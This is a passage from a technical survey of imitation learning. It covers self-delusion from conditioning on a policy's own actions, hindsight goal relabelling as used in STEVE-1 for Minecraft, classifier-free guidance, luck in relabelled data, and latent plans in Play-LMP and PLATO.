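Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found that freezing this part made their own policies worse. They attribute the problem with long histories to gaps in the data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrations by skilled people cover few of the histories that a less skilled policy produces. In one simulated task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places between episodes. The researchers trained the network to count the buttons pressed so far, which seems to be exactly the information the task required. Its counting improved on new recordings of experts, but on the policy's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%,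 and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Replacing the full history with a few key frames, such as the moments when a button went down, worked better.

More data can also help. With little data, P2P, the game policy with 200 frames of history, tended to copy its own past actions and neglect the screen. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) found that larger networks and more data reduced this tendency. Access to past actions also made P2P play more like a person, holding an action for several frames before switching. Robotics researchers usually have much less data, and *Workspace Models* (2026) still lists causal confusion and copycat behaviour among the risks of giving robots long histories.

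### The prize and the frog

Even a perfect model of the demonstrators can go wrong when it uses its own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows the prize's location always opens the right box, and a model learns from recordings that leave out what the expert knew.

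The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of one half, and when the expert opens box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. But suppose the model chooses a box itself. It picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as evidence, as it would the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*.

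Let θ be the location of the prize, a the choice of box, and o what turns out to be inside. The model went wrong by *conditioning* on its own action, which means treating the action as evidence about θ:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The remedy is to treat the action as an *intervention*, written do(a), which means that it was set from outside and did not depend on θ:

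$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), which says how likely the expert would have been to choose a if θ were true. Without this factor, the policy can learn from the results of its actions, but the choice of action alone tells it nothing about where the prize is. Before it opens the box, its two predictions are

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta,a)P(\theta \mid a)=1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta,a)P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

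Experience may not correct the error. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a gambler faces five levers. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a copy of the expert pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. The failure divides the odds that lever 3 is the best, relative to any other lever, by three. But the copy also treats its own pull as the expert's, which multiplies those odds by six. Overall, the failed pull doubles the odds in favour of lever 3.

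Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for such a copy. In one, it pulled lever 3 nineteen times and won only five times, although lever 1 was the best. In another, it also got stuck on a wrong lever, and in the third it happened to settle on the right one. When the copy treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several levers and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of each of the three runs.

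Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, varied the reliability of the expert and of the feedback in a similar game. Small changes determined whether the copy eventually matched the expert or repeated its first choice through 2,000 pulls. This fits the arithmetic above. If the best lever paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a failed pull would divide the odds that the copy had chosen the best lever by 19, while its self-inference would multiply them by six, so the odds would fall overall. The copy was also less likely to get stuck when the expert was less reliable, because the expert's choices, and hence the copy's own, were weaker evidence.

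Asking for an outcome can cause the same kind of error. In *goal-conditioned planning*, a user specifies a desired result and the policy takes the actions that are likely given that result. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing the result is an action, so it should not count as evidence about hidden facts. Suppose players dig straight down only when they already know diamonds are below. In their recordings, a game that ends with diamonds is evidence that there were diamonds below the player. If a user then asks for diamonds, the policy may dig straight down as if the request were also evidence that diamonds are there.

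### Relying on future actions

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on its own attempts would correct self-delusion. The test used a simulated padlock with 15 switches, ten with the same correct setting in every game and five with a random one. The model was trained on recordings of experts who knew the full code, so it could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the other five. In the recordings, the lock always opened after the expert's last move, and the model predicted that it would open after its own guesses too.

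Further training on the model's own attempts, including failures, largely corrected this false confidence in its guesses but did little to improve the guesses. A measure of the false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while the share of games the model solved rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a problem that involves no hidden facts. In a simple game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win. A heart on the first turn gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the player chooses next, and any other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so when a user asks the model to win, it starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. But when it starts with a diamond, it always chooses two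 more diamonds and wins, because no other sequence that starts with a diamond wins.

The model's first move reflects how the recorded players would have finished, even though the model would finish better. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. It could make a policy less likely to start projects that most demonstrators fail to complete. Bratman's planners, by contrast, can start a long project because they expect to stick with it.

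Training the model on its own winning games gradually removes the problem. The odds that it will start with a diamond are one to two at first and double with each round of retraining, so after three rounds they are four to one. Douglas and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of games with a fixed length, repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy. They also tested retraining in noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random. Two rounds raised the model's average score when it went first from 0.71 to 0.83, with a win scoring one point and a draw half a point. However, their measure of the mismatch was slightly higher at the end than at the start, so the better scores don't show that the model had become more coherent.

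### Preferences and facts

So far, inferring something from one's own actions has produced both commitment and delusion. The difference lies in what the hidden variable affects. Call the variable z, and let h_t be everything that has happened up to time t. The probability of a demonstrator's trajectory is then a product of two kinds of factor:

$$P(\tau \mid z) = P(o_1 \mid z)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t, z)\;P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, z)$$

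The factor π describes how the person acts, and the factor after it describes how the world responds. If z is a free preference, such as wanting a house more than a cave, it appears only in π. The world responds the same way to the same actions, whoever takes them, so a perfect copy that infers z from its own actions reproduces the demonstrators' mixture of trajectories. The copy has no particular goal beforehand and acquires one by acting as if it had it, so it cannot be mistaken about which goal it has.

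If z is a fact that the demonstrator knew, it also affects how the world responds. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who slow down because the forecast warns of ice. A self-driving car that copies them without access to the forecast may treat its own high speed as evidence that the road is clear of ice. Vuorio and colleagues note that such errors are small when the world's responses reveal most of the truth, and large when most of the evidence comes from the demonstrator's choices.

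The same distinction applies to writing. A language model that picks a name for a character in a story should keep using it. But if the model guesses who wrote a real research paper (an example from Douglas and colleagues), the guess is not evidence of who wrote it.

Treating every action as an intervention would prevent these false beliefs, but it would also stop the policy from committing to a preference. In the earlier example with actions a and b, the observations reveal nothing about the goal, so a policy that ignored its own actions as evidence would keep the probability of goal 1 at 0.5. It would choose action a with probability 0.5 at every step, just like a memoryless policy. Ortega and colleagues use the same symbol for facts about the task and for the expert's intentions, but the two need different treatment.

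Some actions depend on both a person's goal and what the person knows. Suppose half of all drivers prefer the left-hand road home and half prefer the right-hand road. The right-hand road is jammed one day in five, and drivers can hear about the jam in a traffic report. Drivers who prefer the left always go left. Those who prefer the right go right on clear days. On jammed days they go left, except for the one in 20 who miss the report and go right. The recordings show which way drivers turned, but not their preferences or the report.

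When a recorded driver turns left, the probability that the driver prefers the left rises from 50% to 84%, and the probability of a jam on the right rises from 20% to 33%. If a copy without access to the report turns left, it can safely adopt the preference, which will keep it on the left-hand road at the next junction. But its own turn is not evidence about the traffic, so the probability of a jam is still 20%.

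A right turn is more dangerous. One in 81 recorded drivers who turned right met a jam, but the copy will meet one on a fifth of its right turns. Suppose it then sees brake lights, which are five times as likely in a jam as on a clear road. The probability of a jam is now 56%, but a copy that treats its own turn as evidence will estimate it at 6% and may brake too late.

The copy should therefore use its past turns to keep to a preference, and use only what it observes to estimate the traffic. The recordings alone don't show how to separate the two, since some people turned left out of preference and others because of traffic. Vuorio and colleagues' method handles part of the problem. The policy first explores the world itself, and a second network learns to infer hidden facts from how the world responds. But this network could not infer a preference, because a preference does not change how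 the world responds.

A simpler remedy is to give the copy the traffic report, both in training and when it drives. If the report shows that the right-hand road is clear and the copy still turns left, the turn can only indicate a preference for the left, and the copy can safely keep acting on that preference.

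## Giving the policy a goal and labelling goals in hindsight

A copy that receives the traffic report no longer has to guess whether the road is clear. Engineers can treat the goal in the same way and make it an input. A *goal-conditioned policy* receives a description of the desired outcome along with its observations, and it trains on the same cloning loss as before, with the goal g added:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, g)$$

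*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of how robots learn, gives essentially this formula for behavioural cloning, with g standing for the robot's task.

In the earlier example, people with goal 1 chose action a 80% of the time. A policy that receives goal 1 as an input chooses a with 80% probability at every step, including the first. It doesn't have to infer the goal from its own past actions, so it keeps the goal when those actions drop out of its context window, and an early mistake cannot make it switch to goal 2. Even a memoryless policy can keep to one goal as long as the input stays the same.

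Recordings of people seldom include the goal g. *Hindsight relabelling* supplies one by treating an outcome that a trajectory reached as its goal. If a recording ends in a cave, every action in it becomes an example of how to get to a cave.

### From missed shots to demonstrations

Hindsight relabelling comes from reinforcement learning. Kaelbling proposed the basic idea in 1993, and *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) made it popular. The paper gives the example of someone learning hockey who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss, because the shot earned no reward. But the shot would have scored if the net had been farther to the right, so it is still a good example of how to hit that spot.

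Their method stores each attempt with its original goal, and again with a goal that the attempt did reach. In one test, an agent had to set a row of switches to a target pattern by flipping one switch at a time, with no sign of whether it was getting closer. A standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 switches without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

Changing the goal afterwards is legitimate because the goal is a preference and doesn't affect how the world responds to an action. A puck hit the same way slides the same way whatever the player was aiming at.

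This method still has to estimate how good each action is for each goal. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, removed that step. Their agent tries to reach a goal, and a program relabels the attempt with the states it actually reached. The program then clones the actions as if an expert had taken them, and the agent tries again with the new policy. Any later state in a trajectory can serve as the goal for any earlier action:

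$$\mathcal{D}_\tau = \{(s_t,\ a_t,\ g = s_{t+h},\ h) : h > 0,\ t+h \le T\}$$

Here s_t is the state at time t, and h is the number of steps between the action and the goal. A trajectory of T steps yields T(T−1)/2 examples, so 100 steps yield 4,950.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the environment is deterministic and the data include every possible action in every situation, the policy that best fits the relabelled data is also the most likely to be at the goal when time runs out. This criterion does not penalise indirect routes to the goal.

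In *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019) relabelled demonstrations by experts. They knew the goal of each demonstration and used relabelling to get more examples from a few demonstrations. If an expert passes through a doorway on the way to a far corner, for instance, the first part of the route also demonstrates how to reach the doorway. Ding and colleagues assumed that the expert always takes the fastest route, so each part of it is the fastest way between its two ends.

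Ghosh and colleagues' proof allows demonstrators to take detours but does not allow for chance events, whereas Ding and colleagues' justification assumes that demonstrators take no detours. Ordinary Minecraft play includes plenty of detours and chance events, so it satisfies neither assumption.

### STEVE-1

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) used hindsight relabelling to turn VPT, the cloned Minecraft policy, into an agent that follows instructions. The paper represents goals using MineCLIP, an existing network trained on online Minecraft videos and their transcripts. MineCLIP converts 16 frames of video (0.8 seconds) into a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to clips that show similar things. It also converts written phrases into lists of the same kind. A goal is the list for a 16-frame clip that shows the desired result, such as a player chopping a tree.

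The training data contained 54 million frames, about a month of play. Contractors played 39 million of them, and various versions of VPT generated the other 15 million. To label the data, a program takes a stretch of 640 frames, or 32 seconds, and moves forward by a random number of frames between 15 and 200. Suppose it lands on frame 90, where the player is hitting a tree trunk. It gives frames 1 to 90 the goal "hitting a tree trunk", in the form of the MineCLIP numbers for the clip at that point. It moves forward again, perhaps to frame 230, where the player is digging, and gives frames 91 to 230 that goal. An average stretch gets about six goals.

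Lifshitz and colleagues put several goals into one sequence, a method they call *packed* hindsight relabelling. VPT has a memory of about six seconds, so just after the goal changes, its memory still contains frames from the pursuit of the old one. Packed sequences train it to follow the new goal despite those frames.

The generated play was also deliberately erratic. At each frame, control had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing from one version of VPT to another (about once every 50 seconds), and the agent had a 1 in 750 chance of turning to face a random direction (about once every 38 seconds). A policy trained to imitate this data without goal labels would learn to change course for no reason. STEVE-1 receives a goal label that accounts for each new course, so it can learn to change course when the goal changes.

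To follow written instructions, the policy needs one more network, which converts the numbers MineCLIP produces for a phrase into numbers for a matching clip. The team labelled 2,000 clips by hand to train this network, then used MineCLIP to find about 50,000 more matches between phrases and clips. The whole training run cost about $60 in rented computing because VPT had already learned most of the skills.

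### Making the goal count

A goal given to a policy may have little effect on its behaviour. Lifshitz and colleagues found that STEVE-1 often behaved as VPT would have without instructions. They note that Baker and colleagues had seen the same tendency in the version of VPT that received captions of players' commentary.

A likely reason is that the loss rewards accurate predictions, and the goal often adds little to them. If the last six seconds show a player chopping a tree, the network can predict the next blow without the goal. Captions add even less, because players only sometimes talk about what they are doing.

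STEVE-1 counters this with *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generators. In training, the program hides the goal 10% of the time, so the network also learns to predict actions without one. During play, the network calculates two sets of scores for the possible actions, one with the goal and one without, and the program combines them:

$$\text{score}(a) = (1+\lambda)\, f(a \mid o_1,\dots,o_t, z) - \lambda\, f(a \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

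Here f is the network's score for action a, z is the goal, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. Converting scores to probabilities gives

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a \mid o, z)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o, z)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

where o stands for all the observations so far. The fraction is above one for actions that the goal makes more likely and below one for actions that it makes less likely, and λ exaggerates the difference.

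Suppose that a policy standing at the trees cuts wood 90% of the time and walks on 10% of the time when it has no goal. With a cave as the goal, it walks on 40% of the time but still cuts wood, out of habit, the other 60%. With the same goal, it walks on 80% of the time at λ = 1 and 96% of the time at λ = 2.

STEVE-1 did best with λ between about 5 and 7, and worse at higher values. With guidance, it collected 7.5 times more dirt and 15 times more wood than without it.

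### What STEVE-1 could do

Lifshitz and colleagues tested STEVE-1 on short tasks, running ten episodes of two and a half minutes for each instruction. They compared it with a version of VPT with no goal input and with Baker and colleagues' results for the version that received text. The table shows how many times more STEVE-1 collected, or how many times farther it travelled, when given the relevant instruction.

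| Measure | Compared with VPT without a goal | Compared with VPT given text |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 75 | 3.3 |
| Wood | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Seeds | 22 | 8.1 |
| Distance travelled | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The figure for dirt is so high partly because VPT without a goal collects very little of it, since players seldom have a reason to. Some of STEVE-1's advantage may also come from skill, because it had extra training on contractors' recordings. Dividing the first column by the second suggests that the version of VPT with text collected about 23 times as much dirt as the version without a goal, but only 1.1 times as much wood, even though its episodes were twice as long. So the text strongly affected some behaviour and hardly affected the rest.

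Comparisons between instructions to the same agent are better evidence that the goal matters. STEVE-1 collected an average of 0.7 pieces of dirt when told to break a flower, 9.2 when told to get dirt, and 26.7 when the instruction combined five similar phrases about digging and dirt. When the instruction was about something other than a given item, STEVE-1 also tended to collect less of that item than VPT did without a goal. The goal therefore suppressed competing activities as well as encouraging the requested one, which a remedy for switching should do, but Lifshitz and colleagues did not count how often the agent switched.

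STEVE-1 sometimes matched a clip too loosely. Given a clip of someone punching a cow, it might punch the nearest animal. It could also match a clip too closely. If the clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks, although the player was probably trying to break one.

The method worked less well on longer tasks. When Lifshitz and colleagues asked STEVE-1 directly for a tower or for wooden planks, it almost always failed. When they asked for dirt first and then a tower, it built one 50% of the time, and when they asked for logs first and then planks, it succeeded 70% of the time. So it could often do both steps, but it rarely did the first when asked only for the second.

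The labels help to explain this, because a goal is never more than 200 frames, or ten seconds, after the action it labels. In most clips of tower-building, the player was probably already holding the blocks ten seconds earlier, so few examples with a tower as the goal show anyone fetching them. Lifshitz and colleagues tried maximum distances of 300 and 400 frames, but performance fell. They suspect that actions are less related to outcomes farther ahead, which makes the labels noisier.

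Later Minecraft agents changed how users specify goals. *GROOT* (2023) takes gameplay videos as instructions and describes STEVE-1 as limited to short tasks that a 16-frame clip can express. *MineDreamer* (2024) turns an instruction into a series of imagined steps. By 2026, goal inputs are also common outside Minecraft, as in the robot policies that Lian and colleagues tested. In reinforcement learning, researchers have moved from relabelling an attempt with one goal to learning about hundreds of goals at once.

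### What happened and what the player wanted

Suppose a player sets out to find diamonds. She walks to the hills and digs for four minutes, then sees a village, goes to look at it and is still there when the recording ends. If a program labels the recording with its final state, every action becomes an example of how to reach a village, including the digging.

The effect on a policy depends on how many players do this. Suppose 100 players start at the same place, with hills to the west and a village to the east. Fifty want to see the village and walk straight there. The other fifty want diamonds and go west, but 20 of them get distracted and end up in the village. The program labels 70 recordings as journeys to the village, and 20 of those begin by going west. Given the village as its goal, a policy that fits these labels perfectly will start by going west 29% of the time. If the labels were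 the players' real goals, it would always go east.

The policy that goes west may still reach the village, because the players it copies did. That would count as success by Ghosh and colleagues' standard, which depends only on where the policy is when time runs out. The labels are still false by Ding and colleagues' standard, because those 20 players did not take the fastest route.

Labels based on only the next few seconds avoid most of this trouble. STEVE-1's method labels the walk west with the goal of being a little farther west, and the digging with the goal of a deeper hole. These labels are accurate, but they turn the data into a series of short tasks that all succeed, with no record that the player was searching for diamonds or of when the player abandoned the search.

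A hindsight label that names a village as the goal can mean that the player's actions lead there or that the player wanted to go there. The first meaning is enough for a policy that only has to reach a village on request. But a policy meant to pursue projects as single-mindedly as its demonstrators needs labels closer to what the players wanted, because otherwise it has no examples of people sticking to a plan for longer than the labels cover.

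### Inferring the goal from the whole path

Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, give relabelling a firmer basis. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from an agent's behaviour and infers the reward that the agent was trying to earn. In their version, the probability that a trajectory τ was an attempt at task ψ is

$$p(\psi \mid \tau) \propto p(\psi)\exp\Big(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t,a_t) - \log Z(\psi)\Big)$$

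Here p(ψ) is how common the task is, and the sum is the total reward that the trajectory would earn if ψ were the task. Z(ψ) corrects for how easy it is to earn reward on that task. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum argue that people infer someone else's goal in much the same way.

The correction matters because almost any recording looks like a success at an easy task. Suppose collecting dirt and building a house are equally common tasks, and a recording of someone building a house would earn a total reward of 5 for the first and 3 for the second. Without the correction, collecting dirt comes out about seven times as likely as building a house. But if log Z is 5 for dirt, because nearly everyone picks up plenty of it, and 1 for the house, the corrected totals are 0 and 2, which makes the house about seven times as likely as dirt.

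Labelling a trajectory with its final state is a special case of the formula, in which the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere other than the goal and zero for everything else. The label is therefore correct for a player who cares only about where the recording ends. Eysenbach and colleagues call this reward convenient but say it is rarely the measure of success people care about.

A more realistic reward would also count the time spent. The four minutes of digging would then be strong evidence against the village as the goal, since someone who wanted to go there would not have dug. But the formula assigns one task to the whole recording, and the distracted player had two. Eysenbach and colleagues also derive a version that labels each step separately, which could assign the digging to diamonds and the walk to the village.

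Either version needs a set of possible tasks and a reward for each. These are easier to write down for a simulated robot that has to run in various directions than for everything people do in Minecraft. Eysenbach and colleagues also had a different purpose, which was to train an agent. They prove that their labels bring the training data closer to the behaviour of an ideal agent, whatever the original agent was trying to do. This supports using the labels for training, but it is weaker evidence that they match what people intended.

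### Habits that outvote the goal

Even accurate labels can produce a poor policy. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that cloning relabelled data amounts to two steps. The first mixes together the actions of everyone who passed through a situation, whatever their task. The second gives more weight to the actions that more often led to the desired outcome:

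$$\pi(a \mid s, g) \propto p(g \mid s, a)\,\beta(a \mid s)$$

where β(a | s) is how often people took action a in situation s, and p(g | s, a) is how often they later reached g.

The example of the trees and the cave shows how the first step does harm. Of 100 players at the trees, 90 cut wood and ten walk on. Suppose nine of the 90 and six of the ten reach a cave within the period the labels cover. Nine of the 15 players who reach a cave then cut wood first, so a policy that fits the labels perfectly will cut wood 60% of the time when its goal is a cave, even though walking on is six times as likely to lead to one.

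More data or a larger network would not change these proportions. In a simple example with two tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues found that relabelled cloning did 13% worse than the policies that had produced the data. In a small navigation test, agents pursued one goal nine times as often as the other. Relabelled cloning learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one.

The mixing is harmless if people with different tasks never encounter the same situations, and it can help if they act alike in the situations they share. It does harm when they need different actions in the same situation. An ordinary clone is also likely to switch goals in these cases, so hindsight labels work least well where they would be most useful.

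Eysenbach and colleagues' remedy is to train a second policy without a goal and divide by it:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s, g) \propto \frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}\,\beta(a \mid s, g)$$

Here π_N is the policy without a goal, and β(a | s, g) is the goal-conditioned policy that produced the data. If β equals π, this is the formula for guidance with λ = 1, which raised the probability of walking on from 40% to 80%. Guidance, which Lifshitz and colleagues borrowed from image generators, therefore also corrects for the mixing of tasks.

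On a set of standard tasks, the remedy improved results by a median of 3%. The median improvement rose to 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues changed the tasks to make some actions much more common than others, and to 62% when they did the same with goals. They suggest that the standard tasks may be easy by accident, because their data are spread evenly. The small amount of dirt that VPT collected suggests that data from people's play are not.

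Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. An action is certain to be a good way to reach the next state, but it is often a poor way to reach a state many steps later. When they added relabelled cloning to a reinforcement learning method, performance got worse. It improved only when they limited cloning to actions that, by the agent's own estimate, brought it closer to the goal.

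### Luck

A relabelled action also gets credit for outcomes that were due to chance. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a choice between a safe option and two gambles. The safe option always pays 1. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but loses so much the other half that its average is −2.5. The recorded players choose each option equally often. Among those who ended up with exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe option and one-third gambled and won. A policy with a payoff of 1 as its goal copies these proportions and averages

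$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

The policy does so badly because the data labelled 1 excludes the gamblers who lost, so the gamble always pays off in that data. The error resembles self-delusion, except that here even the demonstrators didn't know the hidden fact, which was how the gamble would turn out.

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained in this way can reach a goal reliably only if knowing the goal does not help to predict how the world will respond:

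$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, g)$$

"Dig a hole here" passes this test because digging makes a hole whether or not the player wanted one. "Find diamonds by digging here" fails, since the recordings that end with diamonds are the ones in which diamonds happened to be where the player dug.

Their remedy is to group trajectories so that a trajectory's group depends on the player's actions but not on luck. They then label each trajectory with its group's average result. In the gambling example, everyone who took the gamble that loses on average gets a label of −2.5, including those who won. A policy trained on these labels earned the maximum of 1.0 on a version of this task, while one trained on ordinary labels earned about zero. In the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the policy with group-average labels scored 0.81 out of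 1, compared with 0.57 for the one with ordinary labels.

The method needs a numerical measure of success, which recordings of free play don't provide. STEVE-1 probably reduces the problem of chance outcomes by labelling short segments, since less can happen by chance in ten seconds than in an hour.

### Failure at the original goal

The player who wanted diamonds spent four minutes digging in the wrong place. That could teach a policy where not to dig, but the information is lost when the goal is relabelled as "village". Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, describe this as a general weakness of relabelled cloning. If an agent sets out from A to B and ends up at C, relabelling makes the trip a good example of how to reach C but ignores that it was a bad way to reach B. An agent that learns from its own attempts can therefore keep reinforcing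 its early bad habits.

The method uses each attempt twice, training the policy to repeat the actions when the goal is C and lowering the estimated chance that they will succeed when the goal is B. It uses a second network to decide whether an attempt came close to B. This network learns from the agent's experience how close two states are in time. In a maze, two points on either side of a wall may be close in space but many steps apart.

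This requires a record of the original goal. An agent that sets its own goals has that record, but people in web videos seldom state their goals. STEVE-1's contractor data is a partial exception, because the researchers who collected it had asked the contractors to build a house or make a diamond pickaxe, but the relabelling program did not use these assignments.

Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, do not need to know the original goal. They point out that a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist can also be a successful example of how to reach the dentist, and a negative example of how to reach the office. Their network estimates the value of each action for every goal at once, and it learns about every goal from each step, including goals the agent did not reach.

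They tested it in Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and fighting, with 512 goals such as standing next to a tree or making a diamond pickaxe. Learning about all 512 goals took 34% longer than learning about one. Relabelling each step separately for every goal would have been 264 times slower than their method. The network did well on hard goals but worse than simpler methods on some easy ones. Using the network to guide a second one that received one goal at a time solved this problem.

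This approach can recover the lesson about where not to dig, because "find diamonds" is on the list of goals and the player didn't find any. But it is reinforcement learning, and it requires a program to check from the screen whether each of the 512 goals has been met. It also doesn't reveal which goal the player had in mind, so it could teach a policy how to find diamonds but not how long people keep looking for them.

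### Choosing the next goal

A policy that is given a goal as input and follows it will keep that goal as long as the input stays the same. It may still waver between two routes, such as passing a tree on the left or on the right, because the goal does not determine the route. If the goal is large, such as building a house, the policy may also waver between fetching wood and fetching sand.

Something also has to decide when to change the goal and what to change it to. In the tower test, Lifshitz and colleagues chose both goals themselves and switched from dirt to the tower after a fixed number of frames. The goal changed even if the agent had too little dirt by then, when a person would have seen the shortage and kept digging.

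If a program gave STEVE-1 a random goal from its training labels every five seconds, about as long as each label lasted in training, the agent might pursue every goal competently and still spend the hour wandering. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest that a language model could supply the series of goals instead. The agent would then finish a house only if the language model kept setting the next part of it as the goal, and if the agent responded each time the goal changed, which some policies fail to do.

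## Inferring a hidden plan and holding it

A policy that receives a goal still has to choose how to reach it. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ball next to a cup, which a person can place, toss or bounce into the cup. Recordings of all three methods begin and end with the same scene, so they get the same goal label. A robot that starts to toss the ball and then switches to placing it will probably drop it.

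Their remedy is a *latent plan*, a short list of numbers that summarises a stretch of behaviour. The policy receives it as an extra input and can hold it fixed while acting. A network learns to compute these plans from recordings, without anyone writing them down or labelling them.

### Three networks and one loss

A person in virtual reality controlled a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons, doing whatever seemed interesting. The training program cuts recordings of this play into short windows and treats the last state of each window as its goal, a form of hindsight relabelling. It then trains three networks together.

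The first is the *recogniser*, which reads the whole window, including the part where the person tosses the ball. It outputs a bell curve over possible plans, and the program draws one plan, z, from that curve.

The second is the *decoder*, which is the policy itself. It receives the current state, the goal and z, and has to predict the person's actions throughout the window.

The third is the *proposer*. Its only input is the first and last states of the window, and it also outputs a bell curve over plans. The robot needs it because the recogniser's input includes events that have not yet happened when the robot acts.

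One loss ties the three together:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, s_g, z) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z\mid s_c,s_g)\big)$$

Here κ is the number of steps in the window τ, s_c is its first state, and s_g is its last. q is the recogniser's bell curve, p is the proposer's, and π is the decoder.

The first term is the usual cloning loss. On its own, it would lead the recogniser to encode every detail of the movement in z, and the proposer could not predict such a detailed plan from two states.

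The second term discourages this. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the recogniser's bell curve is from the proposer's. It is zero when the two curves coincide and d²/2 when both have width 1 and their centres are d apart. Reducing it moves the proposer towards the plans people actually followed and the recogniser towards plans the proposer can predict. The weight β sets the strength of both effects.

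When the robot acts, the program discards the recogniser. The proposer receives the current state and a goal from the user, the program draws a plan, and the decoder follows it for 32 steps. The robot takes 30 actions a second, so it gets a new plan about once a second.

The robot commits to a route only for the length of one plan, about a second. If two routes are equally likely and the scene gives no hint of which one the robot is on, each new plan is as likely to change the route as each new action of a memoryless policy. But an action lasts only a thirtieth of a second, so planning gives the robot far fewer chances to switch. In practice, one second is often long enough for the scene to show which route the robot is on. For example, an arm already raised for a toss makes the proposer favour tossing.

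The goal stays fixed when the plan changes, so a new plan can change only how the robot pursues that goal. In one episode, the robot failed twice to close the sliding door and succeeded on its third attempt. Lynch and colleagues did not see such retries in policies cloned from expert demonstrations. They suggest that play teaches recovery because people at play often drop things and pick them up again.

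### Does the plan help?

Lynch and colleagues tested the method, Play-LMP, on 18 tasks such as opening the drawer or pressing a button. One policy trained on play succeeded 85.5% of the time when it received the exact positions of the objects. Eighteen policies, each cloned from 100 expert demonstrations of one task, averaged 70.3%. This comparison mostly tests the value of play as training data. To isolate the effect of the plan, the researchers trained Play-GCBC, which had the same goals and play data but no latent plan. Play-LMP did consistently better, and its lead over the baselines reached 50 percentage points on some tasks.

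Both policies could produce action distributions with several peaks, and both had some memory of the episode. So the plan seems to add something beyond these two features, although Lynch and colleagues measured success rather than how often each policy changed route.

*PLATO* (Belkhale and Sadigh, 2022) later reported a less favourable comparison. Belkhale and Sadigh trained both methods on play by a scripted robot that chose its next task at random and handled objects of varying size and weight. The table gives average success rates in percent for moving a mug.

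| Task | Goal only (Play-GCBC) | Goal and plan (Play-LMP) | PLATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 89 | 88 | 96 |
| Rotating | 80 | 57 | 84 |
| Lifting | 16 | 63 | 82 |

The plan improved lifting a lot, made no difference to pushing, and made rotating worse. Belkhale and Sadigh suspect that people and robots can lift a mug in more ways than they can push or turn it, so the plan has more ambiguity to remove. When there is little ambiguity, a decoder that relies on z performs worse whenever the proposer's plan is slightly wrong. Their policies could output only one action for each input, so the policy without a plan had to average different ways of lifting. Part of the plan's advantage may therefore come from avoiding this averaging rather than from preventing switches.

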